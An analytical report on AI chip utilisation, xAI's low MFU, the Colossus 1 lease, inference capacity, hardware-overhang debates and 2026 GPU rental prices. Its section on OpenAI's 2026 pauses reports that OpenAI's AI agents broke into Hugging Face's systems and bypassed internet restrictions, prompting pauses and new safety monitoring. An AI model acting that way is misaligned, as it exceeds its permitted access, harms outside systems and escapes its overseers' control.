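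Generating a token for one user takes 21 milliseconds, but the chip finishes the arithmetic in 0.07 milliseconds and spends the rest of the time waiting. Adding users barely increases the time per token until the batch reaches 295, after which more users slow one another down without increasing the chip's total output.

Real systems fall short of these limits because they also have to store and read a KV cache of each user's earlier text. The weights of this model leave about 10 GB free on an H100. In a model built like Llama 3.1 70B, that is enough for about 30,000 tokens at 16 bits per number, or roughly 100 tokens for each of 295 users. A company that wants to run a batch of that size has to spread the model over several chips.

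More memory does not remove the problem, because the chip must read a separate cache for each user whose text is different. When running Llama 3.1 70B, the chip does about eight operations for each byte it reads from the cache. An H100 would need to do about 295 to reach its 16-bit peak, so this part of the work uses less than 3% of the peak at any batch size. A typical request in SemiAnalysis's test with coding agents has 142,000 tokens. At that length, one user's cache takes up 47 GB, two thirds as much as the model's weights.

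Reading a prompt is more like training, because the chip processes many tokens at once. A single 300-token prompt is enough to reach the threshold. A service that reads long new prompts and writes short answers can have a much higher MFU than one that does the reverse, even if it is no better engineered.

NVIDIA's H200 has the same processor as the H100 but more and faster memory, so comparing the two shows how much capacity goes unused because of memory. *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, an article by the investment firm Wing VC, reports that the H200's output on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model is up to 1.9 times the H100's. Its memory bandwidth is only about 1.4 times as high, so the rest of the gain probably comes from its larger memory (141 GB instead of 80), which leaves room for bigger batches. The share of peak speed in use can nearly double without any improvement in the software,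 so low utilisation in inference is often due to hardware limits.

### Published MFU figures from 2020 to 2026

Google's researchers introduced MFU in 2022 in their paper on PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters, and calculated it for several older models as well. The larger runs with known figures include:

| Model or system | Year | Chips | MFU |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | NVIDIA V100s | 21% |
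| Gopher (DeepMind) | 2021 | 4,096 TPU v3 | 33% |
| PaLM (Google) | 2022 | 6,144 TPU v4 | 46% |
| MegaScale (ByteDance) | 2024 | 12,288 NVIDIA GPUs | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 2024 | 8,192 to 16,384 H100s | 38–43% |
| Llama 4 Behemoth (Meta) | 2025 | About 32,000 NVIDIA GPUs | 20% or 39%, depending on the peak |

Meta reported using 43% of its chips' peak capacity to train Llama 3.1. This share fell to 41% when it doubled the number of chips, and to 38% when it trained on longer texts. For Behemoth, which it trained using 8-bit arithmetic, Meta reported 390 trillion operations a second per GPU. If the GPUs were H100s, as for its smaller Llama 4 models, this is 20% of their 8-bit peak, or 39% of their 16-bit peak.

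Evidence for 2026 comes mostly from the press. A researcher at one of xAI's rivals told The Information that most of xAI's competitors struggled to use more than 40% of their chips' capacity. Wccftech's *xAI Is Reportedly Using Just 11% of Its 550,000 NVIDIA GPUs* gives 43–46% for Meta and Google. Google reported 52% for TorchTPU, but with a small model, and small models are easier to train efficiently.

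Large training runs have therefore stayed at around 40% MFU since 2022, with a few better results. Staying there has required better software, because engineers now coordinate several times as many chips, and the chips' peak speeds have grown faster than their memory bandwidth. At 40% MFU, even perfect efficiency would yield only 2.5 times as much training from the same chips, about as much as one year's growth in the computing power sold each quarter. The unused capacity therefore doesn't show that hardware is many years ahead of software, at least at companies that train efficiently.

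### How many chips have a job

The allocation rate, the share of installed chips assigned to a job, differs from MFU. Many studies of shared clusters report a third measure, "GPU utilisation", which is the share of time a chip is running any kernel. A kernel that occupies one of an H100's 132 multiprocessors counts as much as one that fills them all, so a chip can have 100% GPU utilisation and a very low MFU.

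Jeon and colleagues at Microsoft (2019) studied about 100,000 jobs on a shared cluster in *Analysis of Large-Scale Multi-Tenant GPU Clusters for DNN Training Workloads*. The GPUs assigned to these jobs were running a kernel only about 52% of the time. The GPUs for large jobs were often spread across several servers, which slowed the exchange of data. Users also held GPUs while their programs loaded data or restarted after failing.

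Allocation rates, the share of GPUs assigned to a job, were higher. In 2021 Hu and colleagues reported rates between 65% and 90% in four clusters at the Chinese company SenseTime. Kokolis and colleagues at Meta (2024) found rates of 83% and 85% in two research clusters with a total of about 24,000 A100s. If the jobs on Meta's clusters ran at 40% MFU, the clusters would have done useful arithmetic at about 34% of their peak speed.

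A 2024 study of language-model development at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, also by Hu and colleagues, found that median GPU utilisation was 97% in one cluster and 99% in another, but a typical GPU had only about 40% of its multiprocessors active. GPU utilisation alone can therefore make a chip seem almost fully used when much of its capacity is idle.

All these clusters date from before the 2026 shortage, and three of the studies cover research clusters, where people try out ideas and make mistakes. A cloud company that rents out chips on long contracts may have allocated nearly all of them, but its customers may still leave them idle, and the allocation rate does not measure this idle time.

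### xAI and the figure of 11%

xAI, which develops the Grok models and became part of SpaceX in February 2026, owned one of the largest known collections of AI chips. In spring 2026, a person who had seen an internal memo told The Information that the company's MFU had been about 11% in recent weeks, on around 500,000 NVIDIA GPUs. Business Insider had reported on the memo earlier. The researcher at a rival company called the figure appallingly low. It was also surprising, because xAI had a reputation for setting up GPUs the way NVIDIA recommends.

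Uneven use was part of the explanation, since researchers start a large job, then stop to study the results before deciding what to do next. *xAI GPU Cluster Utilization Remains Low at 11%* (2026), a personal blog's summary of the reporting, also cites delays in synchronising tens of thousands of GPUs and says some teams reportedly reran completed tests to make their usage look better. Reruns can inflate MFU because a repeated test can need as much arithmetic as the original.

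Several articles treated the 11% as the share of chips in use. Wccftech wrote that xAI could use only about 60,000 of its 550,000 GPUs. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* concluded that 89% of the cluster's theoretical computing power was wasted, and discussed the cost of unused GPUs. By the same reasoning, a well-run company at 40% would be wasting 60% of its chips. The Tom's Hardware article also applied the figure to Colossus 1, xAI's first large data centre in Memphis, although the memo's figure covered the whole company.

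A figure of 11% for a whole company could arise in several ways:

| Chips with a job | MFU of those jobs | Result for all 500,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 11% | 11% |
| 55% | 20% | 11% |
| 27.5% | 40% | 11% |

In the first case, no chip is idle and the programs are very inefficient. In the last case, the programs run as well as those of xAI's competitors, but 362,500 chips are idle. The uneven use suggests that the average may include some idle time, but nobody outside the company has published the breakdown. If 89% of the chips were idle, the others would have to run at their full peak speed, which no large training run has achieved. In each case, xAI got about as much useful arithmetic from its 500,000 GPUs as a company at 40% would get from 137,500.

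The type of work could matter too. xAI had described its training of Grok 4 in 2025 as reinforcement learning on the scale of ordinary training, so its chips may have spent much of their time on inference. An H100 running inference for 32 users at a time cannot exceed 11% of its peak, even with perfect software. But it is unclear from the press accounts how much reinforcement learning the memo covered, and other leading companies also do a lot of it.

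Bloomberg reported problems with the network and the chips, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*. SpaceX had planned to train its most advanced Grok models across three sites, but it ran into delays on the links between them. Colossus 1 was more than ten miles from the other two sites, and its network equipment was ageing. It also mixed several generations of NVIDIA chips, while the newer sites mostly used Blackwell.

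Distance alone should not have been a serious obstacle for the simplest kind of split, which puts copies of a model at different sites. A signal crosses ten miles of optical fibre in about 0.08 milliseconds, and the copies need to exchange results only once every few seconds. Too little bandwidth would cause more delay. In the earlier example with 1,024 chips, links with a tenth of the capacity would lengthen the exchange from 0.35 to 3.5 seconds, almost as long as the whole step.

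The mixture of chips also explains less of the gap between 40% and 11% MFU than the headlines suggest. Tom's Hardware, citing the Korean firm Mirae Asset Securities, reports that Colossus 1 has roughly 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 20,000 GB200s. H100s and H200s have the same peak speed, and a Blackwell chip is about 2.5 times as fast, so the site's peak is about 250,000 H100-equivalents. If every Blackwell chip ran only as fast as an H100, the site would still have 220,000, or 88%, which would reduce an MFU of 40% to about 35%. Engineers could recover some of that loss by giving the faster chips more work. Supporting three types of chip takes extra programming and may cause other delays, but slow networks, uneven use or poor software must account for most of the gap.

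In May 2026 Anthropic, which was short of chips, announced that it would rent all of Colossus 1. The agreement covered more than 300 megawatts and roughly 220,000 GPUs, according to The Decoder's *How Anthropic's 80x growth blew past its own infrastructure*. Anthropic wanted the site mainly for inference. The mixed chips and slow links to other sites made Colossus 1 a poor fit for xAI's largest training runs, but they matter much less for inference, because a server with eight H100s, or a small group of servers, can run its own copy of a model without waiting for the rest of the site.

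The reasons for the lease remain in dispute. Musk wrote that his company had already moved its training to the larger Colossus 2 (Willison, 2026, *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*). That is compatible with Bloomberg's account, because the company may have moved partly to escape the faults of the first site. Weak demand for Grok may also have contributed. The Next Web reports that Grok's downloads fell from 20 million in January to 8.3 million in April. Alderson (2026) compares the company to a commercial landlord in the blog post *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*. He also considers SpaceX's upcoming public share sale as a possible motive, since rent would improve its accounts.

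Anthropic reportedly rents capacity for $1.25 billion a month and Google for $920 million, which would total about $26 billion a year. Anthropic's payment probably covers more than Colossus 1, since Willison noted in June that the company had also booked capacity in Colossus 2. If the payment were all rent for Colossus 1, as The Next Web treats it, it would come to nearly $8 an hour per GPU. Mirae's analysts had expected the site to earn about $3 an hour per GPU, or $5–6 billion a year. Musk described Anthropic's arrangement as a 180-day lease that either side could cancel with 90 days' notice, and left open the possibility of taking the chips back.

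### Measuring inference capacity without relying on peak speed

Peak speed is a poor guide to how many users a chip can serve, so Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index also accounts for memory and the links between chips. Li (2026) introduced the index in November in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*.

The index estimates how many requests from AI agents a chip can handle at the same time. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, describes the test case, in which each request comes with 262,000 tokens of earlier text already in the KV cache and adds about 1,000 new ones. In a model built like Llama 3.1 70B, that cache would need 86 GB at 16 bits per number, more than an H100's memory. Newer models store their context more compactly, but a chip with little memory still has room for few such requests.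 In sessions recorded by SemiAnalysis, agents also started short-lived helpers with fresh contexts, so real demand on the cache varies more than in Epoch AI's steady example.

Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that, by this measure, the inference capacity of all the AI chips sold to date grew 4.6-fold (90% interval: 4.2 to 5.1) between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026. Their peak computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so the average unit of peak capacity could support about 1.8 times as much of this work as a year earlier.

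The main cause was NVIDIA's switch to Blackwell. The GB300, a late version of Blackwell, has eight times the modelled inference capacity of the H200. By mid-2026, Blackwell chips made up 50% of the world's peak computing capacity but about 73% of its capacity for agents. Per unit of peak computing capacity, they could serve about 2.7 times as many requests as other chips on average. Google's TPUv7 supplied another 14% of the capacity for agents.

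NVIDIA's financial reports combine sales of the H100 and H200, which have the same peak speed but very different memory. To estimate the memory bandwidth of the chips shipped, Epoch AI therefore has to model how quickly buyers moved from the H100 to the H200, using six public data points. An error in that model would not change the total in H100-equivalents but could shift the estimate for inference.

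The index measures what the hardware should deliver and does not account for how mature its software is. When Epoch AI checked it against the model Kimi K3, a GB300 delivered only about half of the predicted output. If software reaches half the predicted output on every chip, the 4.6-fold growth still holds. But programmers have had less time to tune their code for the newest chips. If software had reached 75% of the predicted output in 2025 and 50% in 2026, for example, usable capacity would have grown only about threefold.

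Tests on real systems can give very different ratios. NVIDIA claims that the GB300 serves up to 20 times as many coding agents per megawatt as the H200 in Artificial Analysis's benchmark. A GB300 has about twice the rated power of an H200, so Epoch AI's eightfold advantage per chip would be only about fourfold per megawatt. NVIDIA's figure comes from the strictest test, in which most requests must receive at least 180 tokens a second. An older chip can serve few users at once at that speed. The benchmark's requests are also shorter, averaging about 27,000 tokens. Artificial Analysis found that different kernels and settings changed the results significantly, and NVIDIA had tuned the GB300 but not the H200.

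Epoch AI expects growth in inference capacity to slow. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity for agents as those sold a year earlier, compared with 4.6-fold growth in the total. In Epoch AI's model, NVIDIA's next chips, Vera Rubin, have about 2.2 times the inference capacity of the GB300, a smaller gain than the eightfold increase from the H200 to the GB300.

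## The argument that hardware is waiting for better algorithms

If a training run has an MFU of 40%, making its software perfectly efficient would get only 2.5 times as much training from the same chips. A much larger gain would have to come from better algorithms. Forecasters have argued for more than a decade about what would happen if such algorithms arrived when hardware was already plentiful.

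### Three meanings of hardware overhang

AI Impacts uses "hardware overhang" to mean that enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems exists before the software does. The hardware doesn't have to be idle, because its owners can divert it from other work. Many powerful systems would then probably exist soon after the first one appeared. If developers instead finish the software while hardware is still expensive, the first powerful system costs a great deal to run and such systems stay rare for a while. The idea predates GPT-3; LessWrong's *Computing Overhang* lists a 2012 book chapter by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon as its source.

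Andy Jones used the word differently in 2020, to mean money and chips that companies could put into larger training runs but didn't. A third use comes from debates about pausing AI development. If governments stopped large training runs for five years while chip makers kept improving their products, better hardware would build up, and developers might make several years' progress very quickly once the pause ended.

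These meanings are easy to confuse. *Taboo "compute overhang"*, a 2023 forum post, reports that when friends were asked what the term meant, their most common answer was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. The author replied to readers that this claim is empty unless it specifies the algorithms, since very little hardware would be enough with good enough methods. The post suggests measuring how quickly developers could scale up the largest training runs, which is close to Jones's meaning. One reader defended a version of the common answer, in which one or a few easy insights would allow human-level AI on a smaller budget than today's largest runs. That possibility matters, but the number of chips can't show whether it is true.

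### Jones's forecast and the arrival of GPT-4

GPT-3 took $5 million of computing, to which Jones added perhaps $10 million for staff. A project 100 times larger might cost $1 billion, or about 1% of what Google, Amazon and Microsoft together spent each year on research and capital equipment. Waymo, which develops self-driving cars, was raising $2 billion at a time for a technology that Jones considered much further from market. The computing for the larger project would cost between $9 million and $364 million at Jones's two hardware prices of $25 and $1,000 per petaflop/s-day. *Are we in an AI overhang?* predicted that GPT-3 would trigger such projects at Google, Facebook and similar companies within months.

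Jones also listed things that could get in the way. Most of them turned out to be solvable:

| Possible obstacle | Jones's view in 2020 | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| The scaling trend breaks | Expected near 10,000 petaflop/s-days | GPT-4 used about 230,000 and was far more capable than GPT-3 |
| Models can't handle long texts | GPT-3 read 2,048 tokens at a time, and the cost of attention grew with the square of the length | By 2026 coding agents often sent more than 100,000 tokens per request |
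| Training data run out | A model 1,000 times larger would need 10 trillion tokens, which books alone could supply | Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion |
| Networks are too slow | Connecting 500,000 chips is a different problem from connecting 500 | Meta trained on 16,384 chips in 2024 and about 32,000 in 2025 |
| Competition removes the profit | Unlikely to matter while there was so much human work to replace | By 2025 Google and Microsoft each had about five times the capital budget that Jones cited |

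The remaining obstacle was the supply of chips. Jones estimated that GPT-3 needed 1% of NVIDIA's quarterly data-centre sales. On that estimate, a run 65 times larger, completed within a year, would have needed about 65% of a quarter's sales, and several companies were likely to want a run that size.

GPT-4 was about that size. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* implies that its training took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly 65 times the 3.14 × 10²³ used for GPT-3. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, almost three years after GPT-3. Jones had cited a trend in which the compute used in the largest training runs doubled every 3.5 months. At that rate, the increase from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would have taken 21 months. An overhang should have made it faster still, but OpenAI took at least 27 months.

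Other companies were slow too. PaLM, which Google announced in April 2022, used only about eight times as much computing as GPT-3. Nine months after the essay, Jones called it "pretty 'shrill'" in a comment and conceded that events had fallen well short of the fears expressed in it. Jones still believed AI projects could have vastly larger budgets, but had underestimated how hard it would be to persuade the people who controlled the money.

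In the discussion below the essay, Gwern gave a similar explanation, that Google's AI researchers preferred projects with a practical use and that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, expected to build intelligence module by module, on the model of the brain. Two years later Gwern reported that both had moved a long way towards scaling. That supports the view that companies had lacked conviction. But they also had to obtain chips and learn to coordinate thousands of them, and the delay alone doesn't show which of these mattered most. Jones was right that the money existed and that most of the technical problems had solutions, but wrongly assumed that companies could turn money into a trained model within months.

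Much less of this kind of overhang remains. Training GPT-3 took 1% of a quarter's chip sales, or about 0.25% of a year's, so diverting a year's new chips to one training run could have increased its computing power about 400-fold. Colossus 2, the largest known AI data centre, has about 5% of the computing power that the world would add in 2026 at recent growth rates. If a single training run used the whole site for a year, diverting a year's new chips could increase its computing power only about 20-fold.

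Developers now use nearly every chip they can buy, which is a common objection to the argument that hardware is waiting for better algorithms. But many of those chips serve customers, and a company could move some of them to a larger training run if it accepted the lost revenue. A chip shortage is also weak evidence against an overhang in AI Impacts' sense, because the more chips are in use today, the more their owners could turn over to a powerful new system.

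### Modern chess software on old processors

Chess is one of the few fields where forecasters have measured how far hardware was ahead of algorithms. The Elo rating scale covers both human and computer players. In 1997 IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by brute force. It used 32 processors working in parallel, according to IBM's *Deep Blue*, and 480 chips built specially for chess. In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), the forum user hippke tried to find the slowest computer that could reach Kasparov's level with modern software.

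The test program was Stockfish 8, a leading chess engine released in 2016. It played 10,000 games against slower versions of itself and against older engines. To imitate a slow computer, hippke limited how many positions Stockfish could examine, then matched each limit to the speed of an old processor. Stockfish dropped to Kasparov's rating of about 2,850 at 68 million instructions a second, just under the 70 million that an ordinary 486 processor from 1994 manages. At its widest, the gap between the hardware and the software of the time was slightly more than ten years, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in computing power.

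The date is less certain than the gap. In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), hippke replaced the general speed ratings with measurements of Stockfish on old processors, which moved the date from 1994 to 1997. PCs running the software of their own time reached the same level only around 2006. But the speeds in the post could support an earlier date. A 75 MHz Pentium from 1995 examines about 6,200 positions a second, or 140,000 in the 22.5 seconds the test allowed for an average move. With that many positions per move, Stockfish had a rating of about 2,980. hippke warns that the match between speeds and years could be wrong by a factor of a few.

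Good software couldn't make up for every shortage of hardware. Halving the number of positions searched lowered Stockfish's rating by only 14 points at the top of the range but by 335 at the bottom. Old software also did badly on new hardware. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, the old engine Rebel 6 lost all 1,000 games against Stockfish on a modern computer, so the experiment couldn't measure how much weaker it was.

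These results show that computers of the mid-1990s could have played much better chess than they did, but not that programmers of the time could have written the software. According to hippke, Stockfish's developers test changes by playing thousands of fast games. A 2021 processor in hippke's list examines 71.5 million positions a second, about 11,500 times as many as the Pentium. One day of such testing on the 2021 processor would have taken the Pentium more than 31 years. Programmers therefore needed some of the later hardware to find the algorithms that would have run on the earlier hardware.

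Chess programs improved fairly steadily rather than leaping forward when better algorithms appeared. The best PC program had a rating of 1,631 in 1984, and PC programs overtook the best humans around 2005. Programmers used up the hardware overhang gradually, while new hardware kept adding to it.

The figure of 100 to 1,000 is also doubtful for neural networks. Leela Chess Zero, which uses a neural network, needed about twice as much computing as Stockfish to reach a rating of 3,000 on a 1990s processor. Larger networks might not run on such a machine, because they wouldn't fit in its memory. hippke expected future AI algorithms to get 100 to 1,000 times as much from today's hardware. Chess alone is too narrow a basis for that forecast, and hippke also wanted to repeat the test on problems such as speech and image recognition.

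### How many copies the training hardware could run

Training a language model takes far more hardware than running one copy of it. A developer that finished training a human-level model could therefore use the same chips to run many copies at once. This would be an overhang as AI Impacts uses the term, even if the developer had bought every chip for the training run and left none idle.

In *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* (2024), the forum user devrandom estimated the number of copies from Llama 3 70B, which Meta trained on about 24,000 GPUs. One H100 can produce about 2,000 tokens a second with this model, and devrandom assumed that each copy needs 40:

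Copies = (2,000 ÷ 40) × 24,000 = 1.2 million

devrandom assumed that a human-level model would have similar ratios, and argued that a million copies working together could amount to a superintelligence.

The estimate depends heavily on how long the training takes. Training uses about three times as much arithmetic per token as generating text, so at the same MFU a cluster can generate about three tokens in the time it takes to train on one, whatever the size of the model. If it trains on *D* tokens in *T* seconds, it can generate about 3*D* ÷ *T* tokens a second.

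At 40% MFU, 24,000 H100s could train a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens in about eight days. A developer would probably spend months training a model meant to match humans. If a larger model takes the cluster 90 days to train on the same number of tokens, the cluster can then generate 5.8 million tokens a second with that model, enough to run about 145,000 copies. To get back to 1.2 million copies, the developer would have to train on about 124 trillion tokens in the same 90 days.

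devrandom defended the comparison with Llama by estimating how much data a person takes in while growing up. Twenty years of mostly visual input come to about 6 × 10¹⁵ bits, and Llama 3's training text to about 2 × 10¹⁴. devrandom called the two amounts comparable, although the first is 30 times the second. If human-level AI needed 30 times as much data in the same training period, the cluster would have to be larger and could run 30 times as many copies, so this discrepancy would make the estimate too low.

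Memory limits reduce the number again. Fifty copies on one H100 can share a single set of weights, but the chip has room for only about 30,000 tokens of context, or 600 per copy, roughly a page of text. A copy tracking 100,000 tokens would need about 33 GB for that context. If every eight chips shared one set of weights, the whole cluster would have room for about 52,000 such copies. Newer models store context more compactly, so the cluster could run more copies of them.

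One commenter on *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* estimated that if human-level AI required a model with 100 trillion parameters, a million copies would need the memory of around 10 million GPUs, even if each copy's cache took up only 1% as much memory as the weights. Another pointed out that AI companies charged only three to five times as much for writing a token as for reading one, which suggests that generating text isn't so inefficient. The first answered that those prices reflect an average over current requests, many of which need little context, while a human-level worker would probably need a lot.

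It is also unclear what a million copies could achieve together. One reader doubted that 100,000 copies of GPT-4 working together would be as clever as a much better model, and another noted that identical copies might all share the same blind spots. The world already has eight billion people, but devrandom replied that they are poorly organised and busy keeping a civilisation running, whereas the copies could all work on AI research. Developers could also teach one copy a new skill and pass the change to all the others. This would be an advantage over human organisations, but it doesn't show that difficult research would speed up in proportion to the number of researchers.

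With these corrections, the hardware behind a human-level model could probably run between tens of thousands and a few million copies of it. Even the lower end is a large workforce, but the developer would already be running earlier, slightly weaker models in similar numbers, and would have to take chips from customers or the next training run to run the new one. The sudden change would be in the ability of each copy, and its size would depend on how much better the new model was than the last. devrandom also acknowledged that groups of weaker models might reach human level first, using more hardware, which would leave fewer chips for extra copies.

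### Whether hardware would build up during a pause

Some opponents of a pause argue that it would make AI more dangerous, because the jump in ability afterwards would leave less time to study each new level. Others go further and call for faster AI development, so that the most powerful systems always need a large share of the world's hardware. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book about the dangers of superhuman AI, attributes this argument to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in 2023. It calls the argument hollow because Altman later rushed to build far more hardware. The criticism has some force, since new chips add to the stock that a later algorithm could use, even if their owners keep them busy in the meantime. However, a company's motives don't settle whether the argument is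 sound.

In *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, published by AI Impacts, Heninger (2023) searched for cases in which outside events halted progress in a technology and a burst of progress followed. The search covered several hundred graphs from 21 historical case studies and a database of 135 entries. The closest match was the land speed record. The Second World War nearly stopped progress on the record in 1939, while engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record, and speeds rose very fast for two years, though they didn't quite return to the earlier trend.

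Optical cables also showed a pause followed by rapid growth, but for a technical reason, because the next generation of cable needed three improvements at once. Nuclear power is a different comparison. Its advocates hope that lighter regulation would cut construction costs about tenfold, back to the level of the 1960s. Nobody expects costs to fall a millionfold, as they would if the industry returned to the trend of the mid-1960s.

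Heninger concluded that after a pause, AI development would more likely resume at its old pace or a slower one than speed up. Governments tend to extend temporary bans or replace them with permanent rules. Investors and skilled staff leave a banned field, and demand for its inputs falls. For example, American scientists halted all experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974. Strict guidelines replaced the halt a year later, and rules in the field remain tighter than before 1974.

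The search is better evidence against a general law than against an overhang in AI. Few of the technologies had gone through a temporary outside pause, so there were few chances to see one end in a jump. One reader of the AI Impacts post added that most technologies are limited by research into the technology itself, while AI may be limited mainly by computing power, which will keep getting cheaper. Heninger considered the growth of the American navy after the First World War as another possible case in the LessWrong discussion of *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?* But the size of a navy depends mostly on international politics, and the other great powers showed no such pattern.

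Much of the dispute depends on whether chip makers would keep expanding during a pause in AI development. *Against “argument from overhang risk”*, a 2024 forum post, argues that a pause would reduce spending on chips, factories, research and training infrastructure together, so developers would have to catch up on all of them afterwards. If catching up took as long as the missed progress would have taken, AI would still move through each level of ability at the normal speed. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023) argues that developers also learn from each training run, so a run of 10²⁸ operations would go better if they had completed one of 10²⁷ a year earlier, which a pause would prevent.

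One reader of the 2024 post calculated that a training run of the same priority could be about 32,000 times larger after a three-year pause. The calculation multiplied a factor of 64 from three new generations of chips, each four times better, by another 64 from better algorithms and 8 from budgets that doubled every year. The figure for chips is far too high. NVIDIA has released a new data-centre generation about every two years, and computing per dollar has recently grown by 49% a year, or 3.3-fold in three years. If algorithms again matched the gain from hardware, the total would be about 90-fold (3.3 × 3.3 × 8), which is still larger than the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. But the 90-fold estimate assumes that companies would spend eight times as much after three years in which they couldn't train anything larger.

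Readers also objected that chip makers have other customers. Companies would still need chips to run existing models, and NVIDIA would still sell to video-game players. How much this matters depends on the level of sales. In September 2026 the stock was about 45 million H100-equivalents, with nearly 10 million added each quarter:

| Quarterly sales during a three-year pause | Growth in the stock |
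|---|---|
| Keep growing 2.5x a year | 16-fold |
| Stay at the level of September 2026 | 3.6-fold |
| Fall by half and stay there | 2.3-fold |

The stock of AI chips would grow in every case, because it is so new that three years of sales would add a lot to it. But a pause that only stopped sales from growing would remove most of the build-up that opponents of a pause fear. A pause on only the largest training runs would probably affect sales less than one that also limited the use of existing models.

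The design of the pause therefore matters as much as its length. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide "pause button" that would restrict access to computing power. Developers couldn't use the chips that accumulated during the pause until they regained access, which could happen in stages. *Cruxes for overhang* likewise suggests a gradually rising limit on training, or safety checks on large runs, instead of a ban that ends on a fixed date. These measures would prevent a jump in AI capabilities only if companies couldn't evade them and governments didn't suddenly abandon them.

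### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI paused some training in August 2026, after its AI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face's systems. For two weeks it stopped reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release, and it kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Smaller training runs, other research and work on products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). In September, OpenAI confirmed that the pause "did not halt all research". Later that month, the Press Trust of India reported that the company had announced a wider pause, which also covered evaluations and some inference with its most capable models (*OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*).

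These pauses provide almost no evidence about an overhang. At recent growth rates, the world's stock of AI chips increases by about 4% in two weeks, too little to cause a visible jump. OpenAI's competitors could also keep training and buying chips, so chip makers had little reason to cut production.

The new safety measures probably had a larger effect on OpenAI's capacity than any build-up of chips. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers. That offsets about ten weeks of hardware growth for that work. The August pause does show that a company can stop its most advanced training and still have plenty of other uses for its chips. If other developers did the same in a longer pause, demand for chips would fall less than Heninger's argument assumes.

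## Whether demand for AI computing exceeds supply

Most large buyers of AI chips in 2026 wanted more than they could get. Strictly defined, a compute shortage exists when users want more AI computing power at current prices than suppliers can deliver. Nobody can count the work that customers would have done with chips they couldn't get, so analysts look for indirect signs of a shortage in rental prices, capacity sold in advance, limits on customer use, and the growth in tokens relative to capacity.

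### H100 rents from the 2023 shortage to late 2026

H100 rents peaked at about $8 an hour during the shortage that began in 2023, according to *Understanding Nvidia's Upcoming Price Increase for H100 GPU Rentals* (Miller, 2026), an article on an investment site. At that rate, a chip bought for $34,000 earned back its purchase price in under six months, not counting electricity and other costs. By 2025, rents had fallen to between $1 and $2 an hour.

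A lower rent for an old chip is weak evidence of a glut. If a new chip does 2.5 times the work for a similar price, the old one has to become cheaper even when customers want every chip of both kinds. In November 2025, a B200 cost only $0.28 an hour more to rent than an H200, although the B200's peak speed is about 2.5 times as high. The investor Tunguz (2026) writes that supply had "flooded the market" by then. Many investors expected rents to keep falling, because Blackwell chips such as the B200 did the same work more cheaply.

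Over the following winter, H100 rents rose by 30–40%, depending on the months compared. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) puts the rent on a one-year contract at $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026. SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 cloud companies and customers each month and checks their answers against actual deals. It also helps AI companies find chips to rent, which shows it unpublished prices but gives it a financial interest in a busy market.

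Part of the increase in rents came from higher costs. Memory prices rose steeply in January 2026, and server makers raised their prices by more than their parts costs had risen. Some cloud companies then delayed or cancelled new clusters, which left fewer chips to rent than there would otherwise have been. But the world's stock of AI chips was still growing quickly, and customers were renting more chips than ever even as rents rose. A delay in supply alone would not explain this, so demand must have grown too.

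Later figures for the H100 vary widely because they describe different kinds of rental. *算力仍缺、輝達舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升* (聯合新聞網, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, gives market prices from the data company Silicon Data. *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (Asianet Newsable, 2026) reports that the cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand prices, the rates for customers without a contract. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) tracks the prices that 75 providers advertise.

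| Type of H100 price | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| One-year contract (SemiAnalysis) | $1.70, October 2025 | $2.35, March 2026 |
| Market price (Silicon Data) | Just under $2, early 2026 | Nearly $3, August 2026 |
| On demand from Nebius | $3.85, September 2026 | $4.50, October 2026 |
| Median advertised price for a group of chips that includes the H100 (Sarı) | $1.35, October 2024 | $1.60, November 2026 |

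The last row hardly changes, partly because the group also includes weaker chips such as the A100 and the L40S. The mix of providers and models also changes from month to month, so the median can fall even if every provider raises its prices. Providers usually keep advertised on-demand prices fixed for months and change them only when their chips are nearly all rented or sitting idle. Most large customers negotiate contracts privately and may pay quite different prices.

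Two reports of the same data can also differ. In October the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz published rental prices collected by Ornn Data. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* puts the H100's increase since January at 35%, while the Russian article *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) puts it at 54%. The Russian article gives increases of 9% to 143% for different chips. Asianet Newsable gives the same range for how far rents stood above the level they would have reached if chips lost value evenly over six years, so the Russian article may have confused the two measures. It also reports that H100 rents fell about 23% in the first quarter, when SemiAnalysis's contract price was rising fastest. The two price series may cover different parts of the market, but the conflict makes the timing of the recovery uncertain.

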